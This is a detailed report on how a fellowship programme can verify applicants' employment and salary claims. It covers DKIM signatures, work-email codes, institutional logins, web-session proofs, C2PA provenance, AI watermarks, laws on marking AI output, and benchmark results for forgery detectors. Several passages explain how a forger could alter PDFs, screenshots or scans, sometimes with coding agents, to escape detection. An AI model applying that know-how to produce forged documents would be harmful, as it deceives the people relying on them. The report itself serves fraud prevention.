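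The next length up, 1,024 bits, is much more common. Strotmann says almost half of the keys in the 2024 scan had 1,024 bits or fewer, while *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* says most DKIM keys have 1,024. The share was lower in a separate dataset, where 2,048-bit keys outnumbered 1,024-bit ones by about two to one in 2021, according to *most dkim keys seen in 2021 were 2k rsa* (2022). The datasets cover different domains and years, so a third to a half is a reasonable guess for the share of 1,024-bit keys. The current rules still permit these keys but advise against them, according to SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*.

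Google DeepMind announced two results on keys of this length in November 2026. The first concerns an attack from two months earlier, in which researchers forged signatures without finding the private key (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026). Two DeepMind agents repeated the attack in under four days and cut the computing needed from 1,380 core-years to 391 (Antipov, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, 2026). A core-year is one processor core working for a year. Attackers must first get the signing system to sign about four billion inputs they choose.

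The second result is a way to factor 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Antipov reports that one key alone would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years. After preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, the new method should break each further key with about a thirtieth of that computation. Nobody has implemented it. If the estimate is right, each further key would take very roughly 17,000 to 33,000 core-years, or $1.5 million to $3 million at one cent per core-hour.

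Neither result establishes a practical attack on DKIM. Antipov notes that the first attack doesn't apply to a system that computes the hash itself. Mail servers normally do this, so someone who only sends mail through one can't choose the exact input to the signature. DeepMind also estimated a large improvement for short hashes such as SHA-256, which DKIM commonly uses, but has not tested it on keys of realistic size. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

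The fellowship can see the key's length when it fetches the key, and it would be sensible to ignore signatures from keys shorter than 1,024 bits. A 1,024-bit signature is still good evidence about a job offer, because breaking the key would cost far more than the fellowship pays.

### Proving a current affiliation

An offer email can't show whether the applicant works at the company now. To find out, the fellowship can test whether they still control a work account.

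The simplest test is a one-time code. The fellowship finds the company's domain independently, asks the applicant for their address there and sends that address a random code that expires in ten minutes. If the applicant enters the code, either they can read that mailbox or someone who can has given them the code. The employer may be able to read the email, so the fellowship should ask the applicant before sending it and word it neutrally.

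Institutional login is a more informative test. The applicant chooses their university on the fellowship's website and signs in on the university's own page. The university then sends the fellowship a signed statement about the applicant. eduGAIN connects dozens of national login federations, so a fellowship that joins one of them can accept logins from universities in many countries.

The statement can include a category such as student, staff, alum or affiliate, which a code cannot show. But some universities send only an anonymous identifier. The university also learns that the person logged in to the fellowship's site. A great many logins depend on a few keys, so a stolen key could do wide damage (*Mapping Quantum Threats*, 2025).

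eduGAIN doesn't cover the robotics company. The fellowship could let the applicant sign in with a Google or Microsoft work account instead, if the company allows it. That shows control of an account the company manages, but usually says nothing about job title or type of contract.

LinkedIn's workplace verification relies on similar evidence. Members at many companies can verify their employer by entering a code sent to their work address or by using a login system the employer has connected, and their profile then shows the verification. This saves the fellowship from running its own check, but the verification may be old, and applicants write their own job titles. An applicant with a common name could also link to someone else's verified profile, so the fellowship should ask for a message from the account.

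The table shows how these methods handle people who might wrongly appear to be current employees or students.

| Person | Code to work address | Institutional login | LinkedIn workplace verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate with an alumni address | Passes if alumni share the university's main domain | Can show "alum", if the university releases the category | May pass if LinkedIn accepts the address |
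| Contractor | Passes with a company address | Can show "affiliate", though universities use the term differently | May pass with a company address |
| Former employee | Passes until the company closes the account | Passes until the university updates its records | May still show an earlier check |
| Buyer or borrower of an account | Passes | Passes if the owner also shares any second login step | Passes |

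Alumni addresses are the easiest problem to fix, because many universities put them on a separate domain such as `alumni.university.example`. The fellowship can look up which domains each university uses for current staff. To identify contractors, it has to ask the company's HR department, unless the company marks their addresses.

Sold and borrowed accounts are harder to detect. People sell university accounts online, and a friend at the company can read out a verification code over the phone. The false reviewers on OpenReview had all passed a similar email check, most of them with university addresses. Sending a code without warning during a video interview would make borrowing an account less convenient, but a friend who was waiting for the code could still pass it on.

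These tests are cheap and can expose an applicant who has simply invented a job. They cannot confirm a salary.

### Screenshots and live views

The third file in the running example, a screenshot of the applicant's account on the company's staff system, proves almost nothing. Every major browser has developer tools that let a user change the text shown on a page. A contractor could open them, replace "Contractor" with "Senior Engineer" and take a screenshot in under a minute, without AI.

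The browser displays the new words in the page's own font, with the correct spacing and background. The screenshot is then an unedited picture of an altered page, so a detector may find no sign of image editing. An applicant who has never worked at the company could make the same picture from a copy of the page. A screen recording has the same weakness if the applicant changes the page before recording.

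A live view of the account is better than a screenshot. The applicant shares their screen on a video call, and the fellowship asks them to type the staff system's address, reload the page and open a section they didn't expect. Reloading removes simple edits to the displayed page, and the unexpected request means that an applicant faking the account would have to prepare more than one false page.

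But the applicant still controls the computer. A browser extension can change "Contractor" to "Senior Engineer" every time the page loads, and a coding agent can write that extension in minutes. An applicant could also make the browser load a copy of the staff system from their own machine while the address bar shows the real address. Signing in on the fellowship's laptop would prevent both tricks, but it would expose the applicant's password to a stranger's computer and probably break their employer's rules.

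A live view of a staff system can also expose colleagues' names, home addresses or bank details, which the applicant has little time to hide. The fellowship should say beforehand which page it needs to see and should not record the call.

### Cryptographic proofs of a web session

An applicant can't prove what a website showed them by saving the encrypted session and sending it. Under TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the website first proves its identity with a signature. The browser and the website then agree on a set of secret keys, which both use to encrypt and authenticate the pages. Since the browser holds the same keys as the website, the applicant could use them to produce a false page that passes every test.

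TLSNotary and DECO solve this by keeping the full keys from the applicant until it is too late to forge anything.

1. The applicant's software and a second party, the notary, set up the connection together. Each holds only part of the secret keys. The website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The applicant signs in and requests the page. The two parties jointly encrypt the request without revealing the password to the notary.
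3. The encrypted page arrives, and the applicant's software commits to it, which means fixing its content so that any later change would show.
4. The applicant then reveals chosen parts, such as the employer's name and the salary, and hides the rest. DECO can also prove a statement about a hidden value, for example that the salary is above $60,000.

The website's owner doesn't have to change anything or even know about the proof. This is an advantage over signed credentials, since an applicant could use the method with a payroll site whose owner has never heard of the fellowship. Payroll companies may see this as a drawback, and an employer's rules may forbid staff to export data this way.

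An outside firm acting as the notary could secretly give the applicant its part of the keys and help forge a page. The fellowship doesn't have to trust another company if it acts as the notary itself.

| Method | What the fellowship has to trust | Maturity | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view on the applicant's computer | That the applicant has not altered the browser or redirected it | Needs only a video call | The fellowship sees everything on screen |
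| TLSNotary | The notary, the software and the website | Open-source software. Its developers still labelled releases "alpha" in 2025, when it supported TLS 1.2 but not the newer 1.3 | The fellowship sees the chosen parts. The notary may learn which site and when |
| DECO | The same | A research protocol published in 2020, which the blockchain company Chainlink later acquired and has tested in pilots | Similar, but it can prove a fact without revealing the number |

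A web proof shows what the site sent, so it is only as reliable as the site's records. Many staff systems let employees edit their own job title, so a proof of that field would only repeat the applicant's claim. A salary in a payroll system is better evidence because the employer enters it.

Someone also has to write software that finds the salary in each site's data, and update it whenever the site changes. That could be worthwhile for a grant programme that checks hundreds of people against the same payroll site. To check one engineer at a robotics company, the fellowship would do better to ask for the original offer email and, if its signature fails, ask the recruiter to resend the offer.

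## Provenance metadata and AI watermarks

Every check so far depends on the issuer or on a computer system the issuer uses. The tool that made the file can also supply evidence. If an image model marks each picture it produces, a fellowship can look for the mark instead of guessing from the picture's appearance.

The best-known group promoting provenance metadata is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It defines provenance as the facts about a file's history, such as what created it and what later changed it. C2PA (2025) argues that media have become extremely hard to trust now that so many people have powerful tools for creating and editing them. It wants cameras, editing programs and AI generators worldwide to record what they do, though their makers could decline. Such a record would be useful for documents,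 because their appearance reveals so little.

AI developers mark content with provenance metadata, which is signed information stored in the file, and watermarks, which are hidden signals in the content itself.

### How Content Credentials work

C2PA calls its metadata Content Credentials. The name is confusing here, because they describe a file and not a person.

Suppose the applicant asks an image model for a picture of a scanned offer letter with a salary of $82,000. A tool that follows the C2PA standard first writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One might record that a generative model created the picture, and another might give the time. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the tool then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it, usually with a key belonging to the tool's maker. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which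 is normally stored inside the file.

One assertion contains a hash of the picture's data, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The hash prevents the applicant from attaching a genuine photograph's manifest to a forgery, because it would not match the forgery's data. It also exposes any later change to the salary. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new manifest for each change and keep the earlier ones as a history.

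A soft binding is a watermark or a fingerprint (a short summary of how the picture looks) that software can use to search for a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere when the file has lost its own, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. The search can succeed only if someone kept a copy.

Anyone can sign a manifest, just as anyone can sign a job credential, so verification software compares the signer's certificate with a trust list. The list resembles an issuer registry but covers makers of cameras and software rather than employers. If the applicant signed a manifest with a key they generated themselves, the software would report an unknown signer. A manifest from a trusted AI company would show which tool made the picture of the letter, but not whether the robotics company had offered anyone a job.

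### How a detector finds a watermark

A watermark spreads a faint pattern across the whole picture. In the simplest kind, the developer randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, keeps the list secret, and adds each number to that pixel's brightness. In a picture of a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, every pixel becomes one level brighter or darker, which nobody would notice.

The detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by that pixel's number on the secret list, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If pixels typically differ from the average by 50 levels, the total usually lands about 50,000 from zero. In a marked picture, each pixel contributes an extra 1, so the total rises by a million, 20 times the typical chance variation.

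The pattern can survive some damage. If only a quarter of the picture remains and the detector can line it up with the right part of the list, the extra total is 250,000, still ten times the typical chance variation of 25,000. If the developer set the detection threshold at five times the chance variation, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. A lower threshold would catch more damaged marks but raise more false alarms.

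Google's SynthID uses trained neural networks to watermark images and video frames. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google researchers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues report that it had marked more than ten billion of them. A letter is probably harder to mark than a photograph, because faint changes are easier to see on a plain white page.

Anyone can check a C2PA signature with the public key, but a watermark detector relies on secret information, and its developer may limit access so that forgers cannot test their pictures against it. Google's checking service was open only to trusted testers in October 2025, but the following month Google added a check for its own images to the public Gemini app.

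Most detectors also look only for their own company's marks. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) reports that Meta has released a research demonstration that checks whether an image came from Meta AI. A negative result would not rule out Google's or OpenAI's models.

### Which image generators add a mark

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in early 2024, and Adobe attaches them to images from its Firefly models. Google uses SynthID and is adopting the C2PA standard. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on trust across platforms, though a partnership does not mean that all of a company's products carry SynthID.

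More developers have promised to mark their output under a voluntary EU code of practice. The European Commission lists Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the code asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique meets all the law's requirements.

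These promises leave gaps. Some developers let people download their models, and someone who runs one at home may be able to choose whether it adds a mark. Companies that have not signed may or may not mark their images. So a fellowship cannot assume that a picture from an AI tool will carry a mark it can find.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. That date applied to new systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The later deadline passed three days ago, so there has been little time to see whether they have complied.

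An amendment delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The state then rewrote the law on 30 September, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California. Previously, it covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The rewrite also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label.

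| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with new rules from 30 September |
| Content that needs a mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Form of the mark | Any machine-readable technique that meets the Act's quality requirements | A hidden disclosure of the provider, system, version, time and a unique identifier |
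| Edits that need no mark | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the material or its meaning | Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes |
| Checking tool | Available to people who may see the content | Free to users, with reasonable limits against misuse |

Fines under the European rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules also apply to developers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. California's law will extend to large online platforms on 1 January 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later.

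The EU code covers PDFs and Word documents, the files that a fellowship is most likely to receive. It asks for both signed metadata and a watermark on AI-generated text in these formats, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Signatories must also offer a free detector, with limited exceptions, and make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. If they succeed, a fellowship may no longer have to try one company's detector after another.

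But a real letter with one number changed may carry no mark even if the developer follows all these rules. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude source code and short sequences of numbers from the marking duty. A coding agent could write a short program that replaces "62,000" with "82,000" in the company's PDF, and both the program and the new number would appear to be exempt. A regulator could argue that the altered PDF as a whole is manipulated content, since the guidelines also cover existing material that an AI system changes. California's law helps even less because its marking duty does not cover text.

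### An AI mark on the applicant's letter

Suppose a fellowship asks an applicant for a scan of a signed offer letter, and a detector finds SynthID, Google's AI watermark, in the image the applicant sends. A scanner would not normally add that watermark, so the fellowship has strong grounds to ask how the applicant made the file.

A watermark alone is not grounds to reject the applicant, because it cannot show whether the AI tool added $20,000 to the salary or only removed a shadow. The applicant might have photographed a real letter and asked the tool to remove a shadow from the photo. The tool may have generated a complete new picture and marked all of it, even though the salary was unchanged. The laws exempt minor edits, but they do not forbid developers to mark them.

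An honest applicant's letter may also be marked because it was translated with AI, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules require such a mark. Orrick lists translations among the changes that developers must mark, but William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* report that the same guidelines exempt them. Until regulators settle this, two honest applicants could translate similar letters with different tools and get one marked file and one unmarked. The fellowship should ask both applicants for the letter in its original language.

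The letter could also be genuine and still carry a mark under the EU code, if the robotics company's HR department drafted the offer with a chatbot and exported it as a PDF. Such cases will become more common as developers comply with the code. A mark on a typed letter will then be much weaker evidence of forgery than a mark on a supposed scan.

Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom send forged scans, and 6 of those scans still carry a detectable AI mark. Another 10 applicants are honest but used an AI tool to tidy their scans, which left a mark on each. A detector flags these 16 people, so a flagged applicant has about a 38 per cent chance of being a forger, compared with 2 per cent before the check. That is a good reason to investigate, but rejecting all 16 would turn away more honest people than forgers.

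The other 984 applicants still include 14 forgers, so a clean result lowers the chance of forgery only from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

The fellowship could write to a flagged applicant, "Our software found a sign that an AI tool produced or edited this scan. Which tool did you use, and can you send the original photograph?" It should also confirm the letter with the company, because an applicant who forged the scan could forge the photograph too. Before uploading a letter to an outside detection website, it should tell applicants and read the site's privacy terms, because the letter contains somebody's name and salary.

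### Why a missing mark proves little

Someone can forge a letter in a word processor without AI. The Lehigh student altered his transcripts in Photoshop, and an AI watermark detector would probably have found nothing.

A mark can also disappear without anyone intending to deceive. An email attachment normally keeps its metadata, but a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they shrink uploaded pictures. TechInformed notes that C2PA can make tampering evident but cannot prevent its metadata from being removed.

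The third file in the running example is a screenshot of the staff system. A genuine screenshot usually has no Content Credentials, and one generated by an image model may have lost its credentials before reaching the fellowship, so the fellowship can't tell from their absence whether the screenshot is genuine.

Watermarks should survive ordinary sharing more often than metadata, because they are part of the picture. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version of SynthID available to Google's partners, with other methods of marking finished pictures, and reported that it had state-of-the-art resistance to common changes. This is a good reason to prefer SynthID-O, but a ranking does not show what share of watermarks will survive until the pictures reach a particular fellowship, which depends on the messaging apps, file converters and application forms they pass through.

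The fellowship can test whether its own application form removes marks from pictures. It could submit 20 marked pictures through the form, download them as a reviewer would, and run the detector again. If all 20 kept their marks, it could be fairly confident that the form removes them from fewer than about one in seven pictures. If none kept them, staff would know to ask for files by email before running any check. The test would not cover what happened to a picture before the applicant uploaded it.

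### The Nikon certificates

Signed provenance also fails if a trusted device signs something false. In August 2025 Nikon launched a service that let its Z6 III camera attach a C2PA signature to a photograph as it took it. The service was aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need their photographs to be trusted.

Within weeks, a photographer known as Horshack showed that the camera would also sign images that were not authentic photographs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography to get a valid signature that was misleading about the picture's origin.

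Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images unless their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

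Revoking certificates did not immediately solve the problem either. PetaPixel reported that online checking tools still accepted signed images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. C2PA's software included code to check for revocation, so a better-designed tool could have rejected those images. A fellowship that relies on a checking site should find out whether the site checks for revoked certificates, just as the fellowship needs to check the status list for a signed job credential.

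Even with the camera fixed, an applicant could print a false offer letter and photograph it. The manifest would correctly record that the camera took the picture, but it would not show that the salary in the letter was false.

### What C2PA says provenance can establish

According to an older version of the C2PA explainer, a check establishes that provenance data belong with the file, have the correct form and show no sign of tampering, but it does not establish whether the data are "true". The trust list adds evidence about who signed the data.

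The more recent C2PA explainer says provenance is "not a cure-all" for misinformation. It presents Content Credentials as an addition to media literacy, fact-checking and forensic detection. Fact-checking the offer letter still means asking the robotics company what salary it offered.

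## Looking for signs of forgery in the document

Forensic detection means judging from a file's own content whether someone generated or altered it. A fellowship can use it on a letter even if the company never replies, nobody signed the file and no AI tool left a watermark. It doesn't need the applicant's cooperation either, and it works on the PDFs, scans and screenshots that programmes already receive.

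Software can also examine every file on the day it arrives, including letters from companies that have since closed, without anyone at the applicant's workplace learning of the application. But examining the document addresses only one of the four questions, whether the issuer made this statement.

An examiner can study the file's structure, check whether its contents are consistent and look for traces that editing leaves in its pixels. The examiner can also use software trained on examples, either a classifier built to detect forgeries or a general AI model that accepts images.

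### The history inside a PDF

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as blocks of text, fonts and images, with an index of where each one is. Many programs save edits to a PDF by leaving the old objects in place and adding the new ones to the end of the file with a new index, which is called an incremental update. If the applicant changed the robotics company's letter this way, the fellowship could cut off the added part and read the original salary of $62,000.

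Other clues include metadata that names an editing program, or a font that appears only in the salary. If a forger covered the old number with a white box and typed a new one on top, the old number is still in the file. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) describes a falsified French medical certificate whose underlying text named "Dr MILENKOVIC" while the page displayed "Dr POC". In the study of loan reviewers, Ren and colleagues found the original owner's name still in the bookmarks of some forged pay stubs. No reviewer mentioned it, though a text search could have found it in seconds.

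HR staff fill in templates, merge pages and add electronic signatures in genuine documents, and each step can leave the same traces as a forgery. The software that Millet and colleagues built gave the falsified certificate a risk score of 54 per cent, but it also gave an unmodified letter 33 per cent, mainly because the letter lacked a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

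One remedy is to learn what is normal for each issuer. In *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) present software that profiles each issuer by recording the usual fonts, metadata, number of saved versions and QR code in its genuine files. They tested it on artificial sick-leave certificates from two invented issuers, forging each of 60 test files in six ways.

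| What the forger did | What gave it away | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the date in an ordinary editor and saved | An unfamiliar font and an extra saved version | 60 of 60 |
| Changed the date and exported a new copy | An unfamiliar font and the editor's metadata | 60 of 60 |
| Changed the date, then restored the original metadata | An unfamiliar font | 60 of 60 |
| Removed the QR code | The missing code | 60 of 60 |
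| Pointed the QR code to another website | The web address | 60 of 60 |
| Changed the date using a font already on the page, then restored the metadata | Nothing | 0 of 60 |

The software flagged none of the 60 genuine files. These results are less impressive than they look, because all the files in each row had the same outcome, so each row is closer to two results, one per issuer, than to 60. Without the issuer profiles, the same checks gave every file the same score, whether genuine or forged.

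A fellowship would seldom have such a profile. El Jakani and colleagues' example uses 20 genuine documents. Collecting that many might be worthwhile for payslips from a large payroll provider, or for documents from a university that sends many applicants. But the fellowship has only one letter from the robotics company, and if it contacts the company to ask for samples, it could ask about the letter instead.

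The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a coding agent that rewrites a PDF in the issuer's own fonts has already done most of what that forger did. It would only need to clean up the metadata.

The structure of a signed PDF is also worth examining. El Jakani and colleagues cite earlier attacks that changed what a signed PDF displayed while its signature still passed verification.

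### Dates, sums and templates

A forger who changes one fact may forget another that depends on it. Suppose the company's letter gives a salary of $62,000 a year, paid in monthly instalments of $5,166.67. An applicant who changes the first figure to $82,000 must also change the second to $6,833.33. A letter dated "Tuesday 2 March 2026" would be suspicious because that day was a Monday, and so would a March letter with an address that the company only moved to in June. Reviewers can also compare documents from the same issuer, which is how staff at the University of Missouri-Kansas City noticed that several applicants had used the same transcript.

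The loan reviewers' only valid concerns were about mismatches of this kind, and they missed many more. Ren and colleagues report that 23 of the reviewed files contained internal contradictions, and reviewers noticed the problem in nine. Another 78 were internally consistent but contradicted another file from the same applicant, and reviewers noticed five. Software that extracts and compares every account number, date and amount would probably miss fewer.

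It would also raise false alarms, since honest people can have several bank accounts or move house. The reviewers were suspicious of a large transfer, an account with a zero balance and some tax-form amounts that seemed to be missing their first digits. All three were in the genuine originals, and the tax-form amounts were just less than a dollar.

Consistency checks mostly catch careless forgers. A one-page offer letter contains few facts that could conflict, and an applicant could ask a chatbot to look for contradictions before sending it. Still, the checks take little effort, and any contradiction they turn up gives the checker a specific question for the applicant to answer.

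### Traces in the pixels

A scanned letter is a picture, so the structure of the PDF reveals little about how someone made the letter, and an examiner has to look at the picture itself. A camera's sensor adds faint random noise. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. If the applicant pasted "82,000" from another picture, those pixels may have different noise from the rest of the letter, or may have been rounded a different number of times.

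Many AI image generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which may leave a faint repeating pattern. Frequency analysis, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns, can sometimes reveal it.

Changing a salary on a document alters few pixels, which leaves these methods little evidence to detect. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026) tested detectors on three collections of altered documents, each with fewer than 1 per cent of its pixels changed. Even with improved training data, the detectors' average precision was 8.9 per cent, so, roughly speaking, nine in ten of the pixels they marked were unaltered.

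Ordinary file handling can also confuse detectors. *DocQT* (2026) deals with detectors that flag authentic documents because of unfamiliar JPEG settings, which an honest applicant's scanner or messaging app may well use. Forgers can also hide signs of editing. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, AI text editors now learn to match the font, spacing and background around a changed word, and high-quality reprinting can suppress some of the remaining traces.

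### How detectors do on pictures of text

A classifier learns from many pictures labelled real or fake, then gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. A vision-language model is a general AI model that accepts pictures as well as text, so a reviewer can ask it whether a picture is AI-generated.

In June 2026, *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues) tested both kinds of detector on 20,000 pictures containing text, half of them real and half AI-generated. The real pictures covered 28 languages and included 8,002 screenshots and 1,998 scans or photographs of paper. The researchers matched the fakes to the real pictures by topic and by the mix of screens and paper, removed all metadata and saved every picture in the same format, so that detectors could not rely on such differences.

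None of the 14 specialised detectors or three commercial models reached 80 per cent accuracy; guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows all three commercial models and the four specialised detectors that best illustrate the range.

| Detector | Type | Real pictures passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | Specialised | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| SPAI | Specialised | 87.3% | 45.4% |
| DFFreq | Specialised | 99.6% | 32.5% |
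| AIDE | Specialised | 57.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Commercial | 93.4% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial | 98.8% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 97.4% | 37.8% |

GAPL had the highest overall accuracy, at 79.3 per cent. Most of the other detectors passed nearly all the real pictures but also most of the fakes.

These fakes came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the hardest to detect of the four generators in the study. Claude was right about 95.2 per cent of the time when the fakes came from Qwen-Image-2, which made more mistakes in its text. The presence of text also seems to make fakes harder to detect. When GPT-Image-2 produced ordinary scenes without text, Claude caught 87.3 per cent of them and GPT-5.4 caught 93.3 per cent.

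The commercial models did better on paper documents than on screenshots. Claude's accuracy was 83.7 per cent on paper and 72.1 per cent on screenshots, so it would probably be less useful for checking a screenshot of a staff system than a scanned letter. The specialised detectors tended to do better on screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues then degraded the pictures in everyday ways and reran three of the specialised detectors. JPEG compression cut GAPL's accuracy from 79 to 57 per cent and SPAI's from 66 to 53. DFFreq's fell from 66 to 50 because it labelled every picture real. When random noise was added instead, DFFreq caught 99.6 per cent of the fakes but correctly labelled only 1.2 per cent of the real pictures. A fellowship using DFFreq could miss every forgery sent through a messaging app and wrongly flag almost every genuine letter photographed in poor light.

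### Edits to born-digital documents

TextFake's pictures came largely from news sites and forums, so they only loosely resemble what applicants send. AIGDoc, which Fu and colleagues published in September, is a closer match. It pairs real receipts, invoices, examination papers and other documents with 27,000 AI-made images. Some of these images are entirely made up, while in others an image model changed only an amount, a date or a key term in a real document.

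The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2 per cent accuracy. The researchers' own detector reached 85.3 per cent after training on 46,000 photographed documents and AI reconstructions of them. An ordinary version, trained on photographs of everyday scenes, looked at the centre of each picture and scored 69.5 per cent. Looking at the area with the most text instead raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent, and training on documents raised it further to 85.3 per cent.

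The improvement is encouraging, but it largely disappeared on born-digital documents, which have never existed on paper and are the kind of file that matters most for an offer letter. Fu and colleagues also used two image models to edit such documents. On edits by Nano Banana 2, a Google model, none of the 12 detectors scored above 51.1 per cent, and the document-trained one scored 50. On edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, the document-trained detector scored 65.6 per cent, while PROBE scored 39.1, worse than guessing.

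PROBE gave almost every genuine born-digital file a more suspicious score than the Nano Banana edits. A detector trained mainly on photographs probably scores crisp, computer-drawn text as artificial. An honest applicant who sends the company's original PDF could therefore get a more suspicious score than a forger.

Forgeries made by a coding agent are even harder to detect. The agent changes the text stored in the PDF, and the PDF reader then draws the new salary the same way as every other word on the page. A detector that looks for AI-generated pixels will miss the change because no image model produced any of the pixels.

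Some newer systems try to show where the alteration is. In *TextShield-R1*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to classify a picture as real, fully generated or locally altered, to mark any altered text and to explain its answer. They rewarded the model for choosing the right category, locating the change and reading the altered words correctly.

It classified 88.1 per cent of pictures correctly on the main test, but only 72.9 per cent when they came from unfamiliar sources. That drop matters to a fellowship because its applicants bring letters from hundreds of employers. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 51.7 per cent on the main test. About half the pictures in the whole collection were real, so calling everything real would probably have scored almost as well.

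The marked area is more useful than the category because it shows a reviewer which words to ask the company about, but it is only a rough guide. On the main test, the overlap between the marked and true areas averaged 57.8 per cent of the total area they covered.

### Does dense text help or hinder?

The two large tests seem to disagree about whether more text makes fakes easier or harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors did worse as the amount of text increased. The accuracy of one, Gram-Net, fell from 88.6 per cent on the pictures with the least text to 45.6 per cent on those with the most. Fu and colleagues, however, found that areas with more text made real and fake documents easier to tell apart.

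Fu and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to the cut-off, the score above which a detector labels a picture fake. Many tests set it at 0.5. But dense text lowers the scores of real and fake documents alike, so more fakes fall below 0.5 and go undetected. If the tester lowers the cut-off to match, the detector catches more fakes in dense text than in blank areas. Their results for the detector B-Free show both effects.

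| | Areas with no text | Areas with dense text |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught with the cut-off fixed at 0.5 | 55.0% | 44.8% |
| Cut-off that passes 95% of real documents | 0.779 | 0.214 |
| Fakes caught with that cut-off | 42.7% | 58.5% |

This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. In TextFake, several detectors did poorly on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, so their underlying scores were weak evidence too. The mix of real and fake pictures may also have differed between the sparse and dense groups, and a detector that calls nearly everything real would do well in a group that was mostly real.

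A fellowship that buys a detector should set its own cut-off rather than accept the supplier's default. It could run the software on 200 letters that it has already confirmed with their issuers, and choose a cut-off that flags only two of them. The false alarm rate on similar letters would then be around 1 per cent. The fellowship should repeat this for scans, screenshots and original PDFs, because the right cut-off may differ for each.

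### Newer models and newer tests

The commercial models in TextFake are out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a November test of whether models can identify who or what wrote a text, includes the newer Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These may be better at spotting forged documents, but neither TextFake nor AIGDoc tested them.

Specialised detectors have also improved. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77 per cent accuracy on pictures from GPT-Image-2, the generator that proved so difficult in TextFake. TextFake used different pictures, so the scores are not directly comparable. On a group of document-tampering tests, the detector averaged 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the next best, although an older detector beat it on one test by 92.1 to 81.7.

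Software can sometimes recognise a GPT-Image-2 picture, despite the results in TextFake. The document-trained detector in AIGDoc scored 83.9 per cent on fully generated documents from the same model, while PROBE scored 51.2. Detectors can catch up once their developers have suitable examples to train on, but by then forgers may have moved to a newer generator.

### Why identity cards are different

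Vinogradov argues that people may overestimate the danger from AI-made identity documents. The study tested image models on drawing cards from scratch, placing a clean template in a realistic photograph, replacing a portrait and adding text. Real cards combine features such as laser engraving, tiny text and glittering inks. The models replaced these with smooth gradients, uniform grain and unreadable marks. They also made cruder mistakes, such as adding pictures of bears to Californian driving licences.

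This is a good argument about cards, but it rests on selected examples judged by an expert, so it gives no detection rate. Vinogradov also accepts that blur, poor lighting and compression can hide the signs. The study describes one remedy, a short video of the applicant tilting the card, which shows whether the hologram changes as it should.

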